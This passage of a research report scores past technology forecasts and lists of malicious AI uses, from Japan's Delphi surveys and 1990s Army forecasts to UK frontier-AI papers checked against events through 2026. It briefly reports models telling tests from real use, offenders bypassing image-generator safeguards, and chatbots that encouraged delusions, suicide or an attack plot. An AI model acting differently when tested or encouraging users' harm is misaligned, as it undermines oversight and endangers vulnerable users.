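The surveys also offer some rare evidence about recall. In a conference paper, Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched NISTEP's database of about 10,000 Delphi topics for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and found 122 topics. The fourth survey, in 1987, had 13 of these and the fifth had 14. The number fell to ten, five and one in the next three surveys, then to zero in the ninth, in 2010. It rose to six in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025.

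Kishimoto and Tomizawa connect these figures to waves of enthusiasm for AI in the 1980s and after 2010. Organisers choose the topics several years before a survey comes out, so the list reflects what seemed exciting when they chose it. A Japanese official who relied on the 2010 survey to decide which kinds of AI to watch would have found no topic under the name AI, just as the second wave was beginning.

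The later lists did name some capabilities that followed. In 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, experts considered an AI system that could understand speech and join in a conversation. The 2019 list included measures against disinformation, AI that drafts legal documents and AI that takes over secretarial work. General-purpose AI that outperforms specialists joined the list in 2025. But Kishimoto and Tomizawa's summary of the 122 topics includes none about AI that writes software or breaks into it, two abilities that anyone regulating AI would want on a list. This is only a hint of poor recall, because their search would have missed topics that used neither search term.

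### Dates that slipped and dates that came early

Since the panels didn't compare dates, the evidence on timing comes from individual topics. For example, the surveys repeatedly pushed back the expected date for preventing cancer metastasis, the spread of a tumour to other parts of the body. The 1977 survey expected a treatment by 1993. Later surveys moved the date to around 2000, then to the middle of that decade, then to 2007 or 2011, depending on which panel answered. The ninth survey expected a drug by 2023. The surveys generally placed the treatment 15 to 20 years in the future.

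By contrast, the later forecast for cloning was less accurate than the one made a quarter of a century earlier, although the two questions differed a little. In 1971 experts expected scientists to be able to clone laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. The sixth survey asked about farm animals, and its experts answered 2015. Just after they replied, in February 1997, Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep.

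A Delphi survey reports the median answer, the date by which half of the respondents expect the event. If a minority expects a breakthrough, its answers barely move the median. Yokoo, writing about the cloning forecast in the Japanese original, suggests reading the year 2000 as a sign that about half of the experts thought cloning possible in the long run. Read this way, the date is much less useful to an official who needs to know when to act. A 50% forecast also scores 0.25 on the Brier scale whether or not the event happens.

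Letting experts see each other's answers may make them more cautious. In a study of the tenth survey, Yokoo and Koshiba found that a second round changed the median date for about 20% of topics, usually moving it two or three years later. It also narrowed the spread of answers to around five years in about half of the topics. Later dates would have made the forecasts about cancer more accurate, but would have worsened those about cloning.

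Other Japanese forecasts were also too cautious. Among topics that experts had expected to come true after the assessment date, 20–30% had already done so at least in part. The fifth survey had 46 life-science topics that were expected to come true after 2009, and the panels judged that 29 had done so by the end of that year. In energy and in space, only one or two had. Yokoo warns readers not to assume that a difficult problem in the life sciences must take a long time.

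The British government ran its Technology Foresight Programme in the mid-1990s, with a Delphi survey and 15 panels. Brandes later checked the dates that experts had given and found them generally too early. Haste may have been part of the problem. In 1995 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, complained that tight timetables had pushed panels to draw conclusions before they had fully analysed the data.

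Mullins found no general bias, and the long-term forecasts in her sample were as likely to put an event too early as too late. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, which counts against expert surveys like Japan's and Britain's. This record doesn't support a standard correction, such as adding three years to expert forecasts, because the error depends on the field and can change direction even within one.

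### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

Two studies of individual forecasters help explain which subjects are easier to predict. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with backgrounds in science and industry rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes this method.

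About 45% of the forecasts passed. The judges gave some of their highest marks to cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, and their lowest to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and cheap missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true, though he notes that the book is not entirely clear. If so, they were badly overconfident. Giving each innovation a 90% chance when 45 out of 100 happen produces an average Brier score of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for giving each a 50% chance. Muehlhauser adds that it is hard to know how good a 45% hit rate is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were. A hit rate well below 45% could still be useful if the forecasts were daring,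 but safe forecasts should do better than that.

Albright found large differences between fields. According to Kott and Perconti, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and fewer than half in every other field. Albright's explanation was that by 1967 these technologies were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable, so forecasters could extend the trend. The economist John Kay similarly argues in *the future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) that someone projecting past progress forward from 1966 would have expected too much in transport, new materials and medicine, and too little only in electronics.

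Kott and Perconti studied forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti its director. They took 81 statements from five sets of publications, including an academic book, a news magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They left out statements too vague to score, such as "growing role of information". When a writer said that a technology might arrive if research went well, they treated the statement as an unconditional prediction.

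Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements in their own fields, using published information. A technology counted as available if any developed country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. The scientists could give fractions of a point but mostly gave 0 or 1. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti decided the score, paying special attention to the scientists who knew the subject best.

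The average mark was 0.76. If every statement with at least half a point counts as correct, 81% were correct. The share rises to 89% if a statement only had to point to a line of research that has advanced and is still funded, but that measure counts predictions of weapons that don't exist. The pool also included opposing predictions. One said that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft or ground vehicles, and another said that a laser on a combat aircraft would be able to destroy other aircraft. At least one of them was likely to score well. Japan's surveys sometimes list rival technologies side by side, which has the same effect.

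Here too, information technology scored higher. The 38 statements about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the 43 about guns, missiles, armour and vehicles. A gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance.

These scores look much better than those from an earlier study by Mullins's firm, which Fye and colleagues published in 2013. Kott and Perconti report that only 14% of the forecasts in that study for 11 or more years ahead succeeded, and 38–39% of those for shorter periods. The two studies used different scoring rules as well as different forecasts. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded only if the event fell between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by 2020, so a forecast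 lost no marks if the weapon arrived ten years early.

### What applies to AI forecasts of one to five years

The hit rates of 70% and above don't transfer to short AI forecasts. Japan's panels gave most topics about twenty years to come true, and some of them nearly forty. A list published in 2023 about what AI will do by 2025 allows only two years, and under the 30% rule each event has to happen within about seven months of the predicted date. The closest comparison in the historical record is the 38–39% hit rate that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts of up to ten years, and those covered technology in general.

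Forecasts about computing have been more accurate than those about other fields, and this advantage probably carries over to AI to some extent. It appears in Albright's study, in Kott and Perconti's and in Japan's surveys, which used different methods in different countries. If Albright's explanation is correct, the advantage should be greatest for abilities that improve steadily as computing gets cheaper, and smallest for those that appear suddenly. But most of the successful forecasts were about networks, sensors and ordinary computers. The Japanese surveys did worse on AI, and interest in it fell in those surveys shortly before the field began to advance rapidly.

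Over the long record, predicting what a technology will do has also been more reliable than predicting the equipment behind it. Experts who predicted hotel bookings over a network were right, while those who predicted satellite newspapers were wrong because the service arrived in another form. Lists of dangerous AI abilities can likewise describe what a system would be able to do without specifying the model's size or design. A registry triggered by training compute also has to predict the equipment, which is riskier.

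Panels on AI can obscure a minority opinion, as Japan's did on cloning, and the harm may be greater when the minority expects a dangerous ability soon. Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing the earliest serious estimates along with the median. Surveys of when researchers expect AI to reach particular milestones sometimes report the whole range.

Some causes of failed forecasts matter less for software and over periods of a few years. Developers of a new AI model don't need to lay cables across a country or run a ten-year clinical trial, so the high costs that stopped Japanese transport and energy projects are a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Those costs are more relevant to how widely it is used, which may still depend on equipment, regulation and demand. Japan's assessors had trouble grading adoption, and anyone marking AI lists should expect the same difficulty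 with items about how widely criminals or companies use a tool.

Assessors can score short-term forecasts while the forecasters are still at work and can explain what they meant. Several rounds of AI forecasts can come due in the time Japan waited to score one survey, and a panel can learn from its mistakes before it writes the next list.

Some panellists may work at a company that has already built what the panel predicts for next year, or may have heard about it. Such an item can raise a list's precision without showing any foresight. Thirty-year forecasts don't have this weakness.

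## Whether lists of malicious uses named the right ones

An item on a list of malicious uses predicts both a capability and a use, so it can be wrong about either. Four groups published such lists between 2018 and 2023, and enough time has passed to check many of the items.

### Who made the lists

The oldest list grew out of a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published a year later by Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues (2018), describes what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI. It covers only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or was plausible within five years, so its scenarios run to early 2023. It divides threats into digital, physical and political ones without ranking them.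 Brundage and colleagues warned that some scenarios might prove impossible in that time, or possible but never attempted, and that others were already happening on a small scale.

University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop in February 2019 for 31 academics, officials and company staff, who considered the next 15 years. They ranked 20 crimes by how much each worried them and put fake audio and video at the top (Greatrix, 2020, *AI enabled future crime*). The aim was to let policymakers act before new "crime harvests", according to UCL's press release *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

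The London panel had a more systematic method than the other three groups. Small teams placed each crime on four grids, one each for harm, criminal profit, ease of carrying it out and difficulty of stopping it. The grids had few places at the ends and many in the middle, so a team couldn't call everything extreme. The organisers averaged the results, put them on a common scale and combined them:

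Severity = the lower of (achievability + difficulty of defeat) and (harm + profit)

The first sum represented how likely the crime was to succeed, and the second how much damage it would do. A crime that scored 2.0 on the first and 0.5 on the second had a severity of 0.5, so only crimes that were both feasible and damaging reached the top. The formula does not estimate when a crime will arrive.

The third list, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol's *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, also appeared in 2020. Trend Micro is a cybersecurity company, UNICRI is the United Nations' crime research institute and Europol is the European Union's police agency. They held a workshop in March 2020 with cybercrime investigators, the International Criminal Court and some of Europol's advisers. The report separates already documented misuse from future misuse for which no evidence existed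 yet. It doesn't rank the future scenarios or give them a common deadline.

The most recent list is in *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), published by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It is based mainly on interviews and focus groups with 50 people between June and September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The list has no end date and does not rank the risks, though interviewees brought up disinformation more often than any other. Its division into political, digital and physical threats comes from Brundage and colleagues.

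### Ten scenarios

The scenarios below are specific enough to judge as right or wrong. They aren't a random sample, so the share that were right doesn't show how accurate the lists were overall.

| Scenario | Named | What happened | When | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals clone a voice to get money | 2018, Brundage and colleagues | A British energy company lost €220,000; calls in relatives' voices followed | 2019–2023 | Correct, on time |
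| A fraudster poses as somebody else on a video call | 2018, Brundage and colleagues | The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million | 2024 | Correct, about a year late |
| AI tailors phishing messages to each victim | 2018, Brundage and colleagues | Criminals had AI tools made for the purpose | 2023 | Correct, roughly on time |
| Realistic fake videos of politicians | 2018, Brundage and colleagues | Attack advertisements in the US midterms | 2026 | Correct, about three years late |
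| Personalised disinformation for voters in swing districts | 2018, Brundage and colleagues | No clear case on a large scale | – | Not shown |
| A cleaning robot carries a bomb to its target | 2018, Brundage and colleagues | No known case | – | Wrong for the period |
| Terrorists use driverless vehicles as weapons | 2020, London panel | No known case | – | Not so far; open until 2034 |
| Criminals attack with autonomous drones | 2020, London panel | Armies use partly autonomous drones; no known criminal case | – | Not so far; open until 2034 |
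| Sexual deepfakes | 2020, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol | Widespread abuse, then new criminal law | From 2017 | Correct, but already happening |
| Fake creative work sold under a false name | 2020, London panel (ranked last) | Foraging guides, probably by ChatGPT, sold as human work | 2023 | Correct, ranked too low |

The scenarios that needed only text, audio or images mostly came true, but those that needed a machine to move through the physical world either did not happen or were carried out by people other than those the lists described.

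### Impersonation and phishing

In March 2019, thieves used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to transfer money, according to the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. The London workshop had taken place a month earlier, but UCL did not publish the ranking until 17 months after the theft. The delegates showed some foresight in ranking this type of crime first, but it had already occurred by the time anyone else could read their list.

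Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol imagined a scammer phoning in the voice of an acquaintance and claiming to be stranded abroad without money. By March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission was warning families about such calls. In early 2024 an Arup employee in Hong Kong paid out $25 million after a video call in which the apparent senior colleagues were all fake. Brundage and colleagues had written that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as another person in a video chat, but that wording is too vague to earn them much credit for timing.

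Some of Janjeva and colleagues' interviewees thought voice cloning was already a solved problem, while others doubted it. One asked whom the voice had to convince, and in what setting. Fraud didn't require a perfect fake, because a frightened parent on the telephone is much easier to fool than an expert examining a recording.

The phishing forecast is the best of the ten because the reasoning behind it has held up. Fraudsters used to have to choose between sending millions of crude messages and researching a few victims properly. Brundage and colleagues argued that AI would weaken this trade-off, since a program can do the research and writing for every target. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, only experiments by security researchers, including one in which a program wrote tailored tweets to get people to click a link. By the summer of 2023, a security firm had described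 WormGPT, a text generator that criminals used to write fraudulent business emails. Janjeva and colleagues' interviewees clearly agreed that AI was making fraudsters more capable. The UK government also considered fraud and impersonation among the risks most likely to materialise by 2025.

### Fabricated politicians

Brundage and colleagues described realistic fake videos of leaders making inflammatory comments. Some of the first cases to worry election officials relied on fake audio. Videos with AI-generated voices of politicians spread before Slovakia's election in September 2023, and a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the British opposition, circulated about a week later. Janjeva and colleagues reported nervousness about the elections due in 2024 in Britain, the United States, India and the European Union.

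PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, concluded that AI had not played "an outsized role" in spreading misinformation during the 2024 American election. People who wanted to mislead voters still mostly shared staged or misrepresented pictures. Campaigns held back from using AI partly because they feared how journalists and voters would react.

By the November 2026 midterms, many had lost that fear. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out old social media posts. The posts were real, but Talarico never made the recording, and the words "AI-generated" appeared in type that was easy to miss, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Another group paid for a deepfake of Talarico singing in a dress, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026), which predicted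 that the midterms would be the first American elections in which deepfakes mattered. In June, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) described such advertisements as "everywhere".

Researchers at Wesleyan University had found 33 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI by May. By 4 September they had found at least 164, on which just under $80 million had been spent, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They think the count is too low because they relied on news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring. After the election, Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) put the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. The 2026 total overstates what campaigns spent on faking their opponents, because some only used AI pictures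 in place of stock footage.

The 2018 scenario therefore described the right technique but was about three years early. It was less helpful about who would use the technique. Brundage and colleagues considered the political threats most significant in authoritarian states, although they also worried about public debate in democracies. In the United States, the most prominent users were domestic parties and their allies, who ran the fakes as ordinary advertising. Janjeva and colleagues came closer by urging the British electoral authorities to write rules for political parties' own use of generative AI. American states have been doing something similar. By June 2026, more than 30 had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising, most commonly requiring a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. There was no equivalent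 federal law.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. Part of that verdict needs revising, because fabricated video is now a routine campaign tool. But the lists predicted that voters would be misled, and spending figures don't show that advertisements that use it changed anybody's vote.

### Robots, cars and drones

Brundage and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that slips into a German ministry among the building's own machines, works normally for a while, then recognises the finance minister and explodes. Nobody is known to have tried this. The London delegates put driverless vehicles among their six most worrying crimes because a lone terrorist could use several at once without recruiting drivers. They rated such attacks highly achievable before fully driverless cars were available.

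Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, so the technology is available. But a terrorist can drive an ordinary car into a crowd, whereas using a driverless one requires defeating its safety systems first. The delegates recognised this difficulty but gave it too little weight.

The record on drones is mixed. Islamic State had already flown explosives on hobby drones by 2017, and in Ukraine both armies have used drones that can steer themselves to a target over the last stretch of flight. But Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol thought it "safe to assume" that criminals would soon have tiny drones that recognise a face and carry a gram of explosive, and six years later there is no known case of this.

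The lists contain a good explanation for this pattern. Brundage and colleagues noted that much of robotics had advanced far less than image recognition. The London organisers thought AI better suited to bank fraud than to a pub brawl, and pointed out that criminals can copy, share and sell a digital technique. Janjeva and colleagues applied similar reasoning to biological weapons, since growing a pathogen takes hands-on skill, while writing a convincing email takes only language. Yet the first two groups gave robots and vehicles a large share of their attention. An official using such a list today could reasonably expect malicious uses that need hardware to appear later, at least while robots remain expensive and clumsy.

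### Sexual deepfakes

An anonymous Reddit user began posting fake pornographic videos of actresses and singers in late 2017, before any of the four lists came out. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol wrote in 2020 that, apart from pornography made without consent, they knew of surprisingly few malicious deepfakes. That harm was already under way, so their list gave no advance warning of it. In 2025, the US Congress made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.

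Neither Brundage and colleagues' scenarios nor the 20 London crimes include sexual deepfakes, even though the first examples were already public. The London panel considered blackmail with fabricated evidence, but its method of rating harm gave more weight to threats to society. The panel put AI-assisted stalking in the lowest group because each case affects a single person and the organisers saw no way for it to scale. Each use of software that makes fake nude images from photographs also humiliates one person, but thousands of people can use it on the same day.

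Janjeva and colleagues focused on AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which they called a high-risk growth area. Offenders were already sharing advice on forums about how to bypass image generators' safeguards, so the warning came too late to anticipate the crime. It was still useful to the police because it described a problem that would get worse. Investigators may search for a child who doesn't exist, or dismiss a picture of one who does.

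The London panel rated forgery, meaning fake art or music sold under a false name, as the least worrying item. The delegates pictured a forger trying to fool an auction house with a painting. In 2023 the forgeries that caused alarm were cheap books on Amazon about foraging for mushrooms. They were probably written by ChatGPT, were marketed as the work of people, and contained mistakes about which species are deadly.

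### Working backwards from the harms of 2026

The table below shows whether the lists named each of five harms that had led to lawsuits, new laws or official warnings by the end of 2026.

| Harm | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | London panel, 2020 | Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, 2020 | Janjeva and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fabricated political media | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
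| AI-assisted hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual deepfakes | No | No | Yes, as a present problem | Images of children |
| Chatbots that encourage delusions or suicide | No | No | No | No, but a related case |

The two earliest lists each include three of the five harms, a recall of 60%. The later two look better only if they get credit for harms that had already begun. With so few harms, one more or one fewer would change the figure by about 20 percentage points, and the harms were chosen with hindsight. The last row is more informative than the percentage because it shows that all four groups missed the same harm.

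In October 2026, eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company says it has built strong protections for young users. Such harms are now among the most prominent complaints against AI companies.

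Janjeva and colleagues came closest. They describe Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, and was sentenced to nine years in October 2023. Before the break-in, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion created on the Replika app, which had encouraged his plan. They also cite University of Surrey research which found that Replika tends to accentuate users' existing negative feelings. But they discuss the case under radicalisation and terrorism, with the Queen as the person in danger, and don't consider what such a companion might do to a user who was a danger mainly to himself.

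The interviewers for the Turing Institute could have asked about suicides linked to chatbots, because a case had been in the news about three months before the interviews began. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and that his widow held it partly responsible.

### Harm without an attacker

One explanation is that people chosen to think about attackers will miss harms that don't involve one. The guest lists support this: Brundage and colleagues brought in experts on weapons and hacking, the London workshop included police and defence officials, and Europol invited cybercrime investigators. A psychiatrist or a teacher might have asked different questions. Brundage and colleagues foresaw the relevant ability, a chatbot that wins people's trust through long conversations, but in their scenario a criminal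 uses it to trick somebody, and they didn't consider that the conversations themselves might cause harm.

The Turing Institute's work provides a test because Janjeva and colleagues deliberately looked beyond attackers. Many of their interviewees thought that accidents and careless adoption were a bigger threat than hostile states or lone criminals. The resulting section covers power stations and other critical infrastructure, public services, businesses and amateurs. Its examples include the mushroom books and an Amnesty International campaign that used inaccurate AI images of police brutality, but it does not cover chatbots and their users' mental health.

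So the focus on attackers can't be the whole explanation. In nearly all of Janjeva and colleagues' accidental cases, an organisation or an amateur relies on AI that gets something wrong. A companion chatbot can do harm while working much as its user wants, by being agreeable and always available. One official told the researchers that people now have an "intense one-to-one relationship" with chatbots, but was talking about terrorism. The researchers' remit was national security, and the three headings they took from 2018 had no obvious place for harm to a lonely user at home.

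Sexual deepfakes also count against the simple explanation, because two of the four lists left them out even though they involve an attacker. Like chatbot harm, they hurt private individuals, and the London panel scored crimes against individuals low. This second bias probably matters as much as the first, and inviting different participants wouldn't remove it if the scoring stayed the same.

It would be unfair to mark Brundage and colleagues down for missing chatbot harm, because their report was about malicious use. They said at the outset that they were excluding unintentional misuse, indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise when nobody means harm, such as companies cutting corners on safety to stay ahead of each other. They called these threats "real, important, and urgent", but thought that unintentional harms such as algorithmic bias had received more attention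 than deliberate ones. The same defence largely applies to the London organisers, whose subject was crime. It is weaker for Janjeva and colleagues, who chose to include harm without malice.

The reply is a better defence of the people who wrote the lists than of a government that treats the lists as a general guide to what AI will do. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, had covered the missing subject, including harms to people who trust a chatbot too much or treat it as human. An official who read it alongside the lists would have been warned of these harms more than a year before the Belgian case.

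## What the British government listed in 2023 and what had happened by 2026

In October 2023, a week before it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the British government published three papers on frontier models. They cover accidents, malicious use and what the models might soon be able to do. The main paper, *Frontier AI*, discusses the models' abilities and risks at the time. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* deals with later capabilities and draws on more than 50 experts whom GO-Science consulted between April and September. In the third paper, the security annex, analysts applied the probability yardstick to the period up to 2025.

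### Thirteen capabilities

The first six rows of the table list abilities from Annex A that some experts expected models to gain if the progress of 2023 continued. The next six are abilities that models would need to become more generally capable, though officials didn't promise that these would arrive. The last row is an ability that officials said future models might have.

| Ability | In October 2023 | By December 2026 |
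|---|---|---|
| Handling several kinds of data | GPT-4 accepted text and images | Yes |
| Adapting to individual users | Models did not remember their users | Yes |
| Longer structured text | Models lost the thread in long work, such as a novel | Yes |
| Harder mathematics | GPT-4 came in the bottom 20% in a school competition | Yes |
| Data analysis and charts | Models could already do both | Yes, from the start |
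| Languages with little written material | Training relied heavily on English | Yes, though quality varies |
| Better memory | Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once | Yes |
| Better planning and reasoning | Models often failed at simple problems | Yes |
| Better accuracy | Models regularly made things up | Partly |
| More autonomy | Agents often got stuck in loops | Yes |
| Better grasp of the physical world | Models could answer some questions about stacking objects | Partly |
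| Self-improvement after release | Models did not learn from use | Not in that form |
| Telling a test from real use | Some experts saw early signs | Yes |

Much of the evidence for these verdicts comes from the Government Office for Science's June 2026 scenarios report. Single systems now handle text, images, audio and video, and many can draw on a user's earlier conversations. According to the evaluation group METR, the best models in March 2024 could finish four-minute software tasks on their own about half the time, and by February 2026 they could do the same with 12-hour tasks. The office cautions that this measure covers one kind of work and does not require models to succeed reliably.

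Memory grew faster than the rest. In February 2024 Google announced a version of its Gemini model that could take in more than 700,000 words at once, about nine times Claude's limit four months earlier. Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024) also describes a test on a rare language, Kalamang, which fewer than 200 people in western New Guinea speak. After being given a grammar book and word list, the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. This result doesn't show that models serve speakers of every small language well.

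AI had become much better at mathematics by 2026. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The manuscripts are also evidence of progress in writing longer structured text, since a research paper has to sustain an argument throughout.

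Accuracy varies by model. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess on questions they cannot answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of such questions. A month earlier, the firm had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Progress in robotics is also uneven. The Government Office for Science describes rapid advances but says that hardware and a shortage of data still limit robots. Bommasani and colleagues had reported by 2025 that models could often distinguish tests from real use.

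The item on self-improvement resembles the Japanese forecasts that got the service right and the equipment wrong. Officials in 2023 had in mind a model that improves after its release. Released models still have no natural way to keep learning from experience, so engineers have to retrain them. But AI now does much of the work of building its successors. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The UK government had mentioned a modest version of this, in which AI produces training data or feedback for other models.

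### What the list was worth

Ten clear successes out of 13 is 77%, a little above the usual result for Japan's surveys. This isn't strictly a precision score, because precision requires a stated date and these lists have none. The predictions were also worded so vaguely that they were unlikely to fail. Officials wrote of "enhanced" memory and "improved" planning, and a model that could read 10% more text would have counted as having enhanced memory. A reader in 2023 could not tell whether "more autonomy" meant an agent that got stuck less often or one that could do a day and a half of a programmer's work.

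Some items were barely forecasts. In the discussion paper, the UK government said that frontier models could already plot graphs and calculate key quantities, with varying reliability, and that models were increasingly able to process images and sound.

Recall is harder to measure, but neither list in Annex A includes writing software, which officials treated as an existing ability. By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). A forecast of how good models would become at programming would have been much more useful to an official than one about charts.

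The other omission concerns how models improved. Experts told the UK government either that more computing power and data would be enough, or that developers would need new architectures and algorithms. The Government Office for Science now attributes the largest recent gains to training after the main run, including training models to work through a problem before they answer. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper came closer. It described cheap ways to improve a finished model, such as extra training on good data and software that helps it correct its mistakes, and noted that asking a model to think "step by step" already raised its scores in mathematics and logic.

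The background notes to Annex A give one of the few dates for a capability. Officials expected systems with better planning and memory "before 2024", which was about two months away. The forecast for memory was right. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, which could take in some 300 pages at once. OpenAI did not release o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length, until September 2024, so the forecast for planning was more than eight months early unless a very small improvement counts. Annex A also cites an estimate that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026. In the 2026 report, the Government Office for Science gives a later date for a slightly different measure, saying that public text written by people may run out before 2030.

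The UK government said that average performance improves fairly predictably with computing power and data, but that nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities a larger model would gain, so it left out dates. This is defensible, but it leaves a department with a list of things to watch for and no idea which to prepare for first.

### The judgements that ran to 2025

The security annex is easier to score because many of its judgements have both a deadline and a term from the yardstick. The deadline is slightly unclear, since "by 2025" could mean before the year began or before it ended, and the analysts also wrote of "the next 18 months", which ended in April 2025. The verdicts below are the same on any of these readings. The scores use the middle of each range. The judgement about automated hacking is covered separately, with other forecasts on that subject.

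| Judgement | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely (15%) | No | 0.02 |
| AI progress slows | Unlikely (30%) | No | 0.09 |
| Developers release larger and better language models | Almost certain (97.5%) | Yes | Under 0.01 |
| Open-weight models improve | Almost certain (97.5%) | Yes | Under 0.01 |
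| Criminals use AI to make fraud and other crimes more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely (85%) | Yes | 0.02 |
| Physical supply chains still hinder sophisticated attacks | Almost certain (97.5%) | Yes | Under 0.01 |

The average is about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for someone who says 50% every time. But several of these judgements were very safe, which lowers the average. In October 2023, for example, hardly anyone doubted that developers would release better models. The judgement on the pace of progress was riskier, since a slowdown was a common prediction at the time.

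### DeepSeek-R1 and the open-weight judgement

The judgement on open-weight models came closest to being wrong. On 20 January 2025, about six weeks after OpenAI released the full version of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult American mathematics competition and o1 scored 79.2%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

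R1 had therefore matched a leading commercial model on some tests but had not overtaken the best. OpenAI had already shown results from a stronger model, o3, in December 2024, although customers could not yet use it. The analysts had correctly judged that open-weight models were highly unlikely to be "more capable" than the leaders.

Most of the experts consulted for Annex A thought that open models would not catch up, because the leading laboratories had more money, data and computing power. That view might have misled readers, because by 2026 open-weight models were matching closed ones after about three months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by the Government Office for Science. The Office considers three months relevant to the race between developers but "almost nothing" for society's adoption of AI. Three months is also very little time for officials to prepare for a dangerous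 capability before it appears in an open model.

The UK government also did not foresee the rise of Chinese developers. In 2023 it named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as the likely leaders, suggested Amazon and Apple as newcomers within 18 months, and thought Meta had the resources to compete with open models. It named no Chinese company. In 2026 the Government Office for Science listed DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot among the main developers and called China the leader in open-weight systems. Officials did identify how new competitors might emerge, writing in Annex A that methods needing much less computing power could change who was able to compete. DeepSeek trained its system at a fraction of what Western competitors spent.

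### Old risks, new risks and practical use

The UK government also judged that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones by 2025. It didn't use a term from the yardstick for this judgement, but most of the evidence supports it. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives were using AI to fraudulently get jobs at large American companies. They had run such schemes before, and AI let them do so on a larger scale.

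Deciding what counts as new is difficult. The Government Office for Science reports several prominent cases of harm to people who turned to AI for emotional support. One assessor might call this a new risk, while another might call it a new form of an old one, such as loneliness or bad advice. To make the judgement testable, an analyst would have needed to define "wholly new" in 2023.

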